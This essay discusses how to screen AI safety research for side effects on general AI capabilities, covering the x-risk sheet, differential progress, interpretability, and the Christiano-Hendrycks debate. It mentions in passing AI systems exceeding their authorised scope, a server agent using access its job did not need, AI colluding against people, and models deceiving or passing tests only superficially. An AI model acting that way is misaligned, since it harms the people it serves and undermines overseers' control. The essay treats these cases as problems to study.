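# Screening AI Safety Research for Effects on General Capabilities

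## What the screens look for and where they came from

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, for instance by making them honest or hard to misuse. Some of it also makes the systems better at nearly everything else. People who think AI is advancing too fast consider that a drawback, and over the past few years they have developed several checks that a researcher, funder or reviewer can run on a project before it starts or before its results come out. The checks are rules of thumb, and two of them can give opposite results for the same project.

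Suppose a team wants a language model (a program that learns to write text from a very large body of existing text) to give more truthful answers. The model confidently gives wrong answers to 400 of 1,000 factual questions. The team could teach it more facts and better habits of checking its own reasoning, so that it gets only 300 wrong. Or the team could train it to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, so that it gets 100 wrong and declines 300. Both methods reduce the number of falsehoods users receive, but the extra facts and better reasoning also make the model better at writing code, planning, and doing AI research, while training it to admit ignorance adds nothing to its knowledge.

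*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently limit humanity's potential.) A calibrated model is as confident as its record justifies, and an honest one reports what it internally represents as true. Because accuracy is a general capability, the paper advises researchers who want a clear gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty.

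### The terms

General capabilities are abilities that are useful across most tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and making sequences of decisions in typical environments. They say "typical" because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method beats the others when performance is averaged over all mathematically definable tasks. "General" therefore means general over the tasks people care about.

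A longer list serves as a working definition. It appears as a question in the x-risk sheet, a questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote for researchers to fill in about their own papers. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on training AI systems with specialised feedback, contains a completed sheet. The items on the list fall into four rough groups:

| Group | What counts as a general capability |
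|---|---|
| Learning and modelling | prediction, classification, estimating the state of an environment, generating data, compressing data, supervised and self-supervised learning |
| Thinking and acting | reasoning, planning, research, optimisation, sequential decisions, open-ended goals, recursive self-improvement, access to the internet |
| Serving a user | carrying out clear instructions, helpfulness, informativeness |
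| Cost | efficiency, scalability |

The list leaves out specialised skill in a downstream application, so a better climate model does not count, however much computing went into it. It does include helpfulness and instruction following, which many people in the industry would classify as safety. Read literally, it also includes programs that spot suspicious inputs, because they are classifiers and classification is on the list. Yet Hendrycks and Mazeika use such a program as their model of safety work with few side effects. It is more sensible to ask whether a project improves a system's listed abilities across many tasks.

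A capabilities externality is an increase in general capabilities that a safety project causes as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate it with a researcher who starts from model A and can produce either model B, which scores higher on a safety metric but is otherwise no more capable, or model C, which scores higher on both safety and general capabilities. Model C's gain in general capabilities is the externality. They argue that greater intelligence can help or harm safety, so the improved safety score doesn't show whether model C is safer overall, and they don't call it worse. A later textbook page, the AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities*, gives the example of a more capable language model, which is better at avoiding harmful answers but may also be better at deceiving people.

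Differential progress is progress that improves safety more than general advances would have improved it anyway. The standard example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those in a model's training data. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted the accuracy of image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, against how well the same classifiers detect anomalies. More accurate classifiers were generally better at detection, so a researcher can raise the detection score by building a better classifier, which the rest of the field was going to do anyway. Along that trend, even a perfect classifier would reach a detection score of only about 88, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100. Differential progress in this case means detecting anomalies better than the trend predicts for a classifier of the same accuracy.

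Two standards follow from this, and screeners do not always say which one they are using. A method meets the looser standard if it improves safety by more than any gain in general capabilities would explain. The stricter one requires the method to be capabilities-neutral, meaning that it improves a safety property and leaves general capabilities about the same. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend the looser standard to everyone and the stricter one to the "more precautious".

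### From Bostrom to the x-risk sheet

The idea behind the screens is older than modern language models. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably ban a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He proposed holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards other technologies pose, a policy he called differential technological development. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means of attack. He considered a development neutral for security if it helped offence and defence equally, unless it gave responsible countries an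 edge.

Twenty years later Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his collaborators applied the idea to single research projects rather than whole technologies. Minimising capabilities externalities was one of the three pillars of Pragmatic AI Safety, a research programme he promoted with Thomas Woodside. His paper with Mazeika turned this principle into a procedure in which a researcher measures how much a method improves the safety goal, measures its effect on things that correlate with general capabilities, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores, and compares the two.

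Bostrom sorted technologies by purpose, which works when they are as distinct as a vaccine and a weapon. In machine learning, the same training run can produce both the protective property and the dangerous one, so purpose is a poor guide and researchers have to look at effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika also asked less of the rest of the field than Bostrom had. They wanted to avoid a "safety vs. capabilities" fight, so other researchers could go on advancing general capabilities while safety researchers refrained from adding to them.

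### How a safety project speeds up AI

The most direct route to capability gains is a training method that others can reuse. For example, a team that wants a model to respect human preferences might train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. People prefer smart answers, so the model learns to be more competent as well as more considerate. Hendrycks and Mazeika single out this kind of work, and a much-debated example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for the answers people rate highly. *The Expertise Problem* states on its completed sheet that it advances no applied task directly, but concedes that better reward modelling, meaning better prediction of what people will approve of, could bring capability gains in state-of-the-art systems.

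An insight can spread even when it isn't tied to a method. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, are an awkward example. Some of the work on them took place in the safety team that Dario Amodei started at OpenAI, partly because its members thought that forecasts of AI progress would get people to take safety seriously. Amodei has since confirmed this account. The same curves that help forecasters predict AI progress also help companies predict how much a larger training run will improve a model.

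Tools and benchmarks affect general capabilities more slowly. Good benchmarks make a vague goal concrete and draw many researchers to it, which is why Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend building them. But if a benchmark's scores mostly reflect general ability, those researchers end up improving general ability, even if the benchmark is labeled as safety work.

Safety research can also advance capabilities by making a model fit to sell. Companies hesitate to sell a model that insults customers or makes things up. Research that fixes the problem brings in revenue, which pays for larger models. The size of this effect is very uncertain. In the discussion under Paul Christiano's 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant guessed that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The same person guessed that an extra 2 to 5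 percent of total investment might bring it forward by a week or two, but said they hadn't thought about it much. Both guesses concern a counterfactual effect, which is the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. They are small largely because AI was going to attract a lot of investment anyway.

Safety work can also raise risk by leading a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a company will launch a powerful system once it puts the chance of disaster below 5 percent. Safety work that lowers its estimate from 8 to 4 percent leads to a launch, and the risk from that system rises from zero to 4 percent. If the company had been willing to launch at 8 percent, the same work would have halved the risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches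 people across all kinds of tasks), raises a similar worry that selfish actors will accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

Finally, projects can advance capabilities by training people and attracting attention. According to one comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the main harm came from safety-minded people helping to train language models at all, and the technique they worked on mattered less. Even a public warning about AI draws money and talent to the field, so a screener who counted every such effect would have to reject everything.

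Before-and-after tests on a model can detect the first of these effects, the reusable training method, and sometimes a misleading benchmark. They cannot detect effects that come through insights, sales or careers, so a project can pass the tests and still speed up AI. Screeners can assess those effects only by judgement.

### Is faster progress worse?

All of this matters only if faster general progress raises the risk of catastrophe. The usual argument is that it leaves less time for safety work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that as AI takes over AI research, capabilities may speed up more than safety does, because safety is harder to measure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that developers in a hurry give up some caution for advantage. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works through a scenario by the AI Futures Project,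 a forecasting group. At full speed, the critical period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40 percent. Those figures are one group's judgements, and the paper stresses that they are not estimates. The paper's assumption about learning is more useful. It assumes that moving all computing power into safety research, a twentyfold increase, speeds up learning about safety by a factor of only 2.74. If that is roughly right, money spent late cannot make up for much lost time.

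Others dispute the assumption, including Bostrom, who coined the original idea. In the same 2002 paper, he put superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, since it would help against other dangers and we would have to face its own dangers at some point anyway. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) argues from the interests of people now alive. If they can expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it (the figure if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old), launching at once lengthens the average life as long as *x*, the chance that the launch kills everyone, is below about 97 percent, the point at which (1 − *x*) × 1,400 equals 40. If waiting makes AI safer, some delay is often better, though usually only a few years. The calculation ignores future generations, who are the main concern of many people worried about extinction,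 and a defender of the paper in an online discussion would not endorse its viewpoint all things considered. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. A different objection, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present fairly before arguing against a race, is that safety researchers learn most from the most capable systems and may soon use them as colleagues, so slowing AI would also slow safety research. They also report the fear that a hostile state will develop advanced AI first.

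Hendrycks and Mazeika respond to the point about capable systems by arguing that many neglected safety problems need no new capabilities, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to supply what they lack. This is a decent answer, but it may also weaken the case for screening. If the rest of the field will advance capabilities regardless, one safety team's contribution to them may not matter much.

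The screens are still somewhat useful to someone who sides with Bostrom. If a safety score improved only because the model got smarter, the project added nothing that general advances would not have brought, and that is worth knowing at any speed of progress.

### The order of the screens

The screens roughly follow the order of a project. The team working on truthful answers starts by choosing its problem, and can decide to pursue calibration or honesty instead of accuracy. Next comes the demand question: would AI developers want this result, and for what? A chatbot company certainly wants fewer false answers, but its purpose takes some thought to work out, because it may want a more knowledgeable product or one that admits what it does not know.

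Before settling on a benchmark, the team checks across many existing models whether the truthfulness score rises with general ability, a relationship that researchers have measured for a range of safety benchmarks. Once the method exists, the team runs the model with and without it, on the truthfulness test and on tests of general ability. Finally, the team records its judgement, perhaps on an x-risk sheet, and decides what to publish. The early checks take an afternoon and rest mostly on guesswork. The measurements are more solid, but they come when the team has spent months on the method and is eager to publish it.

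## Choosing a problem and method that leave general ability unchanged

The first screen needs no experiment. A team asks whether its plan could reach the safety goal without improving the system's general ability. If not, the team changes the problem or the method before doing much work on either.

In the fifth post of the Pragmatic AI Safety series (2022), Hendrycks asks how much general progress would help with each of a dozen research areas, and how much progress in each area would help general capabilities. The answers can differ. General progress helps with moral decision-making, because a model that understands the world better will also understand moral situations better, but a model can learn to weigh moral considerations without becoming more capable in general. Research on adversarial examples in images (pictures that an attacker has altered to fool a classifier) scores low on both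 questions, because better classifiers are barely more robust and making them more robust doesn't improve ordinary classification.

If a team's answer to the first question is high, its problem may shrink without the team's help. A high answer to the second means the work has a capabilities externality, which four techniques can reduce.

### Splitting a mixed goal

Many safety goals combine an ability with a disposition to use it well. A team can separate the two by sorting past failures by cause. For truthfulness, it can sort false answers into failures of accuracy, calibration and honesty, and work on the last two.

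The split fails if the team then picks a metric that mixes the parts together again. A common measure of probabilistic answers, the Brier score, takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), squares it, and averages over all answers. Lower is better. Take three models that always state the same confidence:

| Model | Stated confidence | Share of answers right | Calibration gap | Brier score |
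|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.21 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0.09 |
| C | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 0.10 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B's Brier score is less than half of A's because B knows more. Model C understates its confidence and still gets a much better Brier score than A. A team that reported only Brier scores could therefore present extra knowledge as better calibration. Hendrycks advises against using the score as the main summary and prefers measures such as expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. But a model can do well on that measure by giving the same middling confidence every time, as A does.

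Whether research on cooperation between AI systems improves general ability also depends on the method. Agents trained to score well in games where everyone can gain may simply become better players, and so better planners. Hendrycks suggests working on agents' dispositions instead, for example by making them inclined to help strangers and return favours. He also warns that some methods that help AI systems cooperate could help them collude against people.

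### Reading more out of a fixed model

A team can also leave the model unchanged and extract better information from it. Out-of-distribution detection, another name for the anomaly detection described earlier, mostly works this way. A classifier trained to tell apart a hundred kinds of animal will name an animal even when shown a truck. A simple detector flags the picture if the classifier's confidence is low, while a more elaborate one compares the classifier's internal activity with its activity on the training pictures. Researchers compete to build the better detector for the same classifier, whose accuracy doesn't change.

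Many calibration methods have this property too. One popular method divides the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. This makes the probabilities more or less extreme but doesn't change which answer ranks highest, so the model gets the same number of questions right.

However, leaving a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) untouched doesn't guarantee that its general ability stays the same. For example, a lie detector that shows when a model's answer contradicts what it internally represents as true may also let the owner recover the better answer. Hendrycks raises this possibility and suggests that researchers target the model's concept of truth rather than query its knowledge. A screener can ask whether the tool shows people when to distrust the output or gives them better output. In the second case, the tool makes the system more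 capable, even if no one has retrained it.

### Narrowing what the model learns

Some goals do require training. Then the team can restrict what the training data teach.

RLHF and similar methods train a model on task preferences, which are people's choices between answers, and this also makes the model more competent. Hendrycks proposes teaching normative factors instead. These are considerations that bear on whether an act is right, such as wellbeing, impartiality and special obligations to particular people. For example, a rater might decide which of two actions breaks a promise, and training on that judgement would do little to help a model write code. Where a moral theory depends on consequences, he wants researchers to rely on the predictions the model can already make, because building a better predictor for the sake of ethics would also improve general capabilities.

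Narrowing the data also changes what the project achieves. Critics quoted in the same post think models should learn what people prefer, because ethics is too unsettled to teach to a machine. If an assistant misreads its users' requests, teaching it about promises won't solve that problem.

The choice of data can also matter within a single area. Training language models against automatically generated attacks does little for their general ability, whereas training against adversarial examples written by people seems to raise it, probably because the model also learns something about language from them. Two projects described as robustness training could therefore have quite different effects on general ability.

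The technique looks weakest where the narrow skill depends on a broad one. Hendrycks would like AI systems to do original research in moral philosophy, and he argues that this can have few externalities if researchers apply existing abilities and don't try to improve general research ability. But a system that can find the flaw in a philosophical argument could probably find flaws in other arguments too. He concedes that such work could have high externalities if poorly directed.

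### Interpretability with a target

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. In its mechanistic branch, researchers try to recover the algorithms a network has learned. This is the hardest area to screen because they can't say in advance what they will find.

In a 2023 forum post on whether to publish interpretability research, Marius and Lawrence describe several ways it could increase capabilities. An insight could lead directly to a better model, although they knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable. An insight could also inspire someone else's design. Finally, interpretability tools could speed up ordinary development, because an engineer who can see whether a model has learned a concept needs fewer trial runs to teach it.

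Research into how models work had already inspired new model designs. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had described induction heads, components that notice a repeated pattern in a text and continue it. Two papers on new designs cited that work as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed this. One of the designs, H3, offers a substitute for attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the others. When a text doubles in length, attention needs about four times as much computing, while H3's substitute needs only slightly more than twice as much. Observers pointed out in 2023 that neither design had contributed to the best models.

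One participant in that debate concluded that interpretability researchers should choose narrower targets. They argued that exploring a network without a goal turns up whatever is easiest to find, most of which helps capabilities, while studying only a model's values turns up fewer things but a larger share that help safety. Their example was activation addition, which came out of a project on how models represent values and gave people a new way to steer models. Researchers run a model on two contrasting prompts, subtract one set of internal activations from the other, and add the difference back in while the model writes, which pushes its output towards one of the two prompts.

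The opposing side reasonably replied that targeted work may solve its chosen problems faster, but exploration can turn up problems that nobody knew to look for. Targeting isn't a complete safeguard either. Another participant worried about research into when models show situational awareness, which is roughly a model's understanding of what it is and what situation it is in. This is clearly a safety question, yet the findings could help someone build a more situationally aware model.

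Depth of insight may be a more useful guide for a screener than the stated target. Marius and Lawrence see the most risk in foundational insights, which can change how people design or train models. They see less in probing, where a researcher trains a small classifier on a model's internal activity to detect a concept, and very little in another example of a known finding. The details also matter in work on superposition, the way networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. A method that only lists these concepts would probably help capabilities less than a theory that let engineers redesign the model and cut its computing costs by a factor of ten.

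In an opinion included in the same post, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggests asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He expects few beginners will need to ask this, since a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone accidentally advance capabilities.

### The 2022 ratings

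Hendrycks gives his judgements on the twelve areas in words, which the following table condenses.

| Research area | Expected externality | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness (not gaining more power than a task needs) | Avoided by default | It restricts the model's options, which lowers general ability |
| Honesty | Much easier to avoid than in work on truthfulness | It leaves out accuracy, though lie detection might expose hidden knowledge |
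| Moral decision-making | Readily avoidable | Researchers must not model task preferences |
| Automated moral philosophy | Few if well directed, high if not | Researchers should use existing abilities |
| Adversarial robustness | Easy to avoid for images, mixed for text | Image defences lower accuracy, but human-written text examples seem to help models generally |
| Anomaly detection | Especially easy to avoid | Most work uses fixed models |
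| Calibration and interpretable uncertainty | None by default | Many methods leave accuracy unchanged |
| Trojans (hidden behaviour that a secret input triggers) | Unlikely | The attacks are too specific to transfer |
| Transparency, including interpretability | None so far | Its insights had not helped anyone improve models |
| Cyberdefence | Low | Much of the work is engineering on top of existing models |
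| Forecasting for political leaders | Low, but tentative | People should discourage the work if it starts to improve general reasoning |
| Cooperative AI | Avoidable with care | Researchers should train dispositions rather than skill at games |

The list can't show how common neutral problems are, because Hendrycks included only areas where he thought researchers could avoid externalities. He was also rating some of his own work, since he and his co-author were developing ways to limit models' power at the time. His reasons are more useful than his ratings, and most of them come with conditions. For example, he thinks anomaly detection is largely neutral when the model is fixed, and he expects changes to the model's internal representations to do little for general ability. A team can test that expectation for itself.

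The rating of transparency is the most open to dispute. The essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* counts the long study of attention mechanisms as interpretability and credits it with numerous fundamental improvements to models. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Hendrycks set aside research that only "understands models better" in a broad sense, such as work on scaling laws, because he expected some of it to have externalities. The essay's broad definition includes informal analyses by people who were already trying to improve models.

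### One tech tree?

A more basic objection is that no neutral branch of research exists. "It's all one tech tree", wrote a commenter in the 2023 debate, referring to strategy games in which each discovery unlocks others. The commenter thought that understanding a network better improves people's ability to align it and their ability to strengthen it in rough proportion. Some insights might help one slightly more than the other, but nobody could identify them beforehand, and the field might need years to find out. The commenter compared this to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide into a part for reactors and a part for bombs. The commenter also guessed that aiming a powerful system at a chosen goal is harder than building one, so anyone who learns to aim it will have learned most of how to build it.

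Lucius, another contributor to the post by Marius and Lawrence, has a similar view. He thinks that to detect deception reliably, people would have to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, in ordinary code, that is about as good as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Anyone who understood that much could probably build far better models. On this view, interpretability research has had little effect on capabilities only because it isn't good yet. Marius and Lawrence largely agree that as the research becomes more useful for safety, it also becomes more useful for capabilities.

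The objection applies strongly to ambitious interpretability but only weakly to most of the other areas. Neither dividing a model's scores by a constant nor flagging a picture of a truck reveals a principle of intelligence. Training image classifiers to resist attacks has sharply reduced their ordinary accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything improves together. Even within interpretability, many techniques for making networks easier to understand, such as forcing them into separate modules, tend to make them perform worse, as Stephen Casper notes.

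An insight that is equally useful to capabilities and alignment research could still affect them unequally. Some participants in the debate inferred that capabilities researchers would get most of the benefit from any shared insight, because many more people work on capabilities than on alignment. But a new way to improve a model adds little if there are already many easy ones, and a workable way to align it could help a great deal if nobody has one yet. The argument depends on how many alternatives each field has, and nobody in the debate had figures for that.

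Someone who wants to reverse-engineer whole networks should therefore argue that the project's benefits justify its effect on general capabilities, rather than claim that it has no effect. They might argue, for example, that no one can rule out deception by a model without it. Nanda makes a similar point when he calls "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard for the field.

### Problems that need stronger models, and methods too narrow to matter

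Some problems may not show up in the models researchers have. Hendrycks concedes this about mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system with a goal different from the one its developers trained it for. In 2022 he judged that capabilities would have to advance before researchers could make headway on it, and he advised them to work on something else until then. Models have since become much more capable, and safety researchers didn't have to put off their other work in the meantime, so the advice has held up reasonably well for that problem. It suits a research community better than a company about to release a stronger system, because the company can't study that system's failures without building it. Screening could still help the company choose its safety methods, but it wouldn't stop the system itself from advancing general capabilities.

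A method may also leave general capabilities unchanged because it does so little. Research on Trojans has mostly dealt with planted triggers that make a classifier give the wrong label, but a deceptive AI might hide its intentions in some other way. Honesty research in 2022 relied on contrived situations in which researchers goaded a model into lying. Anomaly detection might flag a rogue system only after it is too late to stop it. Hendrycks lists all these criticisms himself.

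He answers that no single method has to solve the problem. Several imperfect protections can together make a disaster less likely, just as a chemical plant needs accurate dials as well as strong pipes. This argument is persuasive for a method with some measurable benefit under realistic conditions, but not for a method that works only in the laboratory. Leaving general ability unchanged isn't enough reason to approve that project. Methods that lower general ability have a related problem, because companies and armies may refuse to use them. Power-averseness, for example, does almost nothing to advance general capabilities, but few organizations would adopt it.

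### Redesigning a project

Suppose a team wants to stop an AI agent that maintains a company's servers from doing damage, such as deleting files it should have kept. The team first plans to show people pairs of finished jobs, ask which they prefer, and train the agent on their choices. People will prefer jobs that avoid damage, but also jobs done quickly and well, so the agent will become more capable in general as well as more careful.

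The team reviews the records and finds damage in 200 of 10,000 jobs. In 90 cases the agent misunderstood the request or failed to foresee what a command would do. In 60 it used access that the job didn't require. In the other 50 it had low confidence in its plan but went ahead without asking. The team drops the first group because those failures reflect a lack of ability, which the rest of the field is already working on. In the remaining 110 cases, the agent failed to be power-averse or to act on its own uncertainty.

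The team leaves the agent unchanged and trains a small, separate checker that reads each proposed action before the agent carries it out. Raters label only whether an action went beyond what the job needed, not whether the job was done well. The checker also reads the agent's confidence and sends doubtful actions to a person.

The redesign has disadvantages compared with the original plan. If the checker catches 70 percent of the 110 cases, it prevents 77 incidents and leaves 123. If it also interrupts 3 percent of the 9,800 harmless jobs, staff will have to answer 294 needless questions. The original plan might have halved incidents across all three groups, preventing 100, and raised the share of jobs the agent completes from 60 to 68 percent.

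The original plan prevented more incidents than the checker, but a more competent agent would have caused fewer anyway. If agents that complete 68 percent of jobs typically cause 130 incidents rather than 200, general ability accounts for 70 of the 100 incidents that the original plan prevented. Its safety gain above trend is then 30, compared with 77 for the checker.

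## Asking whether AI developers would want the result

The company that sells the server agent would probably want either version of that project. A more competent agent would win customers, and the checker would reassure customers who worry about deleted files. A screener who asks only whether AI developers would want the result would therefore get a yes for both, although only one of the plans makes the agent better at most tasks. It is more useful to ask in turn who at the developer would use the result, for what purpose, whether the developer would have produced it anyway, and how soon.

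### Who would use it, and for what

A large developer has many teams, and they want different things. Most demand for safety research falls under one of four purposes:

| Purpose | Likely users | Effect on general capabilities | Effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a stronger model | Teams that train models | Direct | Large if others can reuse the method |
| Cutting cost | Engineers who run models | Direct, since efficiency is on the list of general capabilities | The same budget buys more AI |
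| Releasing a blocked product | Product and safety teams | Often none | Earlier revenue, and earlier exposure to the product's risks |
| Passing an audit | Security, legal and policy staff | Usually none | Small, unless the audit is holding up a release |

A project's stated aim can hide its most likely use. Suppose an interpretability tool finds the parts of a network that matter when a model lies. It may also find parts that hardly matter for anything, which engineers could remove so that the model takes less compute to run. A screener should ask what each team that reads the paper would do with it first.

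What developers actually do is better evidence. Hendrycks has suggested watching for an influx of capabilities researchers. If work on adversarial robustness turned out to be the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, many of them would start working on it, and he thinks safety researchers should then move to something else. This sign comes late, because the method is already public by the time the capabilities researchers arrive.

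A developer can also show that it wants a result by paying for the work in advance. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, built with the help of many mathematicians. Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's funding until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a high score on the problems. Epoch later explained that OpenAI owned 300 of the problems, could see the solutions to all but a held-out set of 50, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Even without training on such problems, a developer can use them to decide which of two training methods produces the better reasoner. A mathematician who contributed to help the public follow AI progress was also doing work that a developer had paid for, perhaps without knowing it.

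OpenAI's funding doesn't prove that FrontierMath sped up AI capabilities, and OpenAI could have commissioned similar problems elsewhere. But someone screening a benchmark can find out who is paying for it and who will see the answers, which is easier than guessing whether AI developers would want it.

### When a safety problem holds up a release

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed in September 2026. If an outside team had found a fix, OpenAI would have badly wanted it.

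That demand helps safety in one respect, because a method protects people only if developers use it, and OpenAI would have applied this one to a leading model at once. By contrast, few organisations would adopt power-averse agents. A screener who passes research because developers would not want the result may be approving work that will never be used outside the laboratory.

The same demand also means the fix would bring forward a release and its revenue. If the fix lowered the risk to just below the level the company would accept, it could even raise the total risk, as in the earlier example of a launch at 4 percent.

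A superficial fix can also have as much release value as a real one. OpenAI needed the model to stay within scope, but a test result stopped the release. A method that taught the model to behave well only in situations resembling the test would have unblocked the product just as quickly. When a problem blocks a release, the screener should therefore ask how the team would know that the behaviour had changed outside the tests that block the release.

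### Does commercial value count as an externality?

In January 2023, two people who have thought hard about this disagreed in the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in the interview that people treat capabilities and alignment as unrelated directions when "they're almost the same thing".

Paul Christiano, who had worked on the early RLHF research at OpenAI, rejected Altman's claim as it applied to the risk that concerned him most, AI that tries to cause harm. He argued that this risk depends on how safe a system is at a given level of ability. Reaching that level sooner doesn't help, because the weaker systems were never going to kill anyone deliberately. He accepted that smarter systems make fewer dangerous mistakes, such as crashing a car, but thought these were a small part of the potential harm from OpenAI's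 research.

However, he thought it would be a bad idea to avoid all safety work that makes AI more useful, because safety researchers would give up realistic approaches, such as RLHF and robustness, in exchange for small delays.

Hendrycks replied that plenty of research improves safety without improving general ability, and pointed to the areas he had rated. He agreed that the underlying goal is a good ratio of safety to capabilities. But he thought people would make bad decisions if they tried to estimate that ratio project by project, because they are uncertain, face commercial pressure, and want to believe in their own work. He thought they would do better to aim for minimal effects on capabilities, even if they sometimes miss. As an example of what can otherwise go wrong, he gave InstructGPT, a model that an alignment team at OpenAI had trained with human feedback. In his view, it made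 ChatGPT arrive far earlier, which made Google more competitive and drew billions of dollars into the field.

Christiano then questioned what counts as an externality. He argued that companies hold back many products because the systems are unreliable, so any robustness research that works on practical systems makes products more valuable. He disagreed even more strongly about honesty, since a model that confidently states falsehoods is a major obstacle for a company such as Google. Hendrycks answered that he did not equate general capabilities with commercial value, because researchers can measure general capabilities, while almost anything can raise the value of a product.

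*When is AI safety research harmful*, a forum essay, helps explain why they talked past each other. In one sense, an AI is more capable if it does more of what the people it works for want. Safety research improves that almost by definition, since those people presumably don't want a catastrophe. In another sense, capability is the range of things the AI can do, which safety research improves only sometimes. The essay's example is teaching an AI human preferences, which may require it to understand human psychology very deeply.

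Hendrycks has the better case on the definition. If every increase in commercial value counted as a capabilities externality, the term would cover nearly all useful safety work, and nobody could test for it by comparing a model before and after the work. But commercial effects may still matter. Hendrycks called them very small compared with the effect of working on capabilities directly, yet much of the damage he attributed to InstructGPT was commercial: a popular product, a worried competitor and a rush of investment. This suggests that a screener who ignores commercial effects could miss a large share of the harm. It doesn't refute Hendrycks, because InstructGPT also made models better at following instructions, which is on his list of general capabilities.

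Christiano instead thought the hype around ChatGPT came from how OpenAI had released it, free and open to everyone. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research without attracting much attention, even though it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. On this view, critics should object to companies creating hype for their own advantage, not to the research that made the product workable. This is a fair point about blame, but it is less useful to a screener, who usually can't control what a developer does with a published method.

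### Does avoiding such work cost more than it saves?

Christiano put the value of a project at its safety progress minus *X* times the amount by which it speeds up AI, where *X* is how much harm a unit of capabilities does relative to the good a unit of safety does. He compared a project that yields 1 unit of safety and 0 of capabilities with one that yields 10 and 1, where a unit of either takes similar labour to discover. He preferred the second, which is worth 10 − *X* by his formula and so beats the first whenever *X* is below 9.

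The result depends heavily on the estimates, so Hendrycks's argument about bias applies here. If the team was too optimistic and its project really yields 3 units of safety and 2 of capabilities, the project is worth 3 − 2*X* and beats the neutral one only if *X* is below 1. A screener who suspects such optimism can repeat the calculation with less optimistic estimates and see whether the decision changes.

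Later in 2023, Christiano estimated that, for safety research as a whole, the harm from capabilities externalities was 1 to 10 percent of the value of the safety work, and nearer 1 percent after allowing for other drivers of AI progress, such as better chips and more experience with products. He also guessed that if safety researchers avoided 30 percent of possible topics, the loss would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all their work by 30 percent, because they would crowd into the remaining topics. These are one person's guesses, and he had worked on the research that critics most often cite. But critics have rarely offered competing numbers, as he complained at the time. If he is even roughly right, a rule against all safety work that advances capabilities would do safety far more harm than good.

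He was more sympathetic to a narrower rule that safety researchers shouldn't deliberately build larger models to study their problems sooner. Such projects speed up AI much more, because that is their aim, and most of the easy discoveries will still be there when stronger models arrive. By contrast, a researcher who avoids every topic with a capabilities externality would never make the discoveries in those areas.

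### Would they have produced it anyway?

The usual defence of a project that advances capabilities as a side effect is that someone else would soon have done it. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, discussed this defence in *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a project proposal from the time of the debate over releasing GPT-2. He thought the best reason for safety researchers not to worry about capabilities was that somebody else would probably do the same work within about six months.

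Krueger mostly agreed with this. He had avoided ambitious projects because he worried about speeding up AI, and he had always seen someone else do them soon afterwards. But as far as he knew, nobody had checked the claim systematically, and he suspected that researchers believed it partly because they wanted to continue their work. He proposed that one to four people study the question, for up to two years if it proved tractable, and write guidelines on when a researcher should drop a project or publish it differently. His own experience is weak evidence, because projects that occur to one researcher tend to occur to others at the same time.

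The defence that others would soon do the work anyway, if true, lowers the project's value as well as its harm. Suppose that for each month sooner a method arrives, it does 10 units of good through safety and 2 units of harm through faster AI. If others would have produced the method six months later, the project does 60 units of good and 12 of harm. If they would have produced it one month later, the project does 10 and 2. The ratio is five to one in both cases, so the defence can't turn a harmful project into a good one. It can only make the project matter less, so a team that is told others will do the work next month should ask whether it has something better to do.

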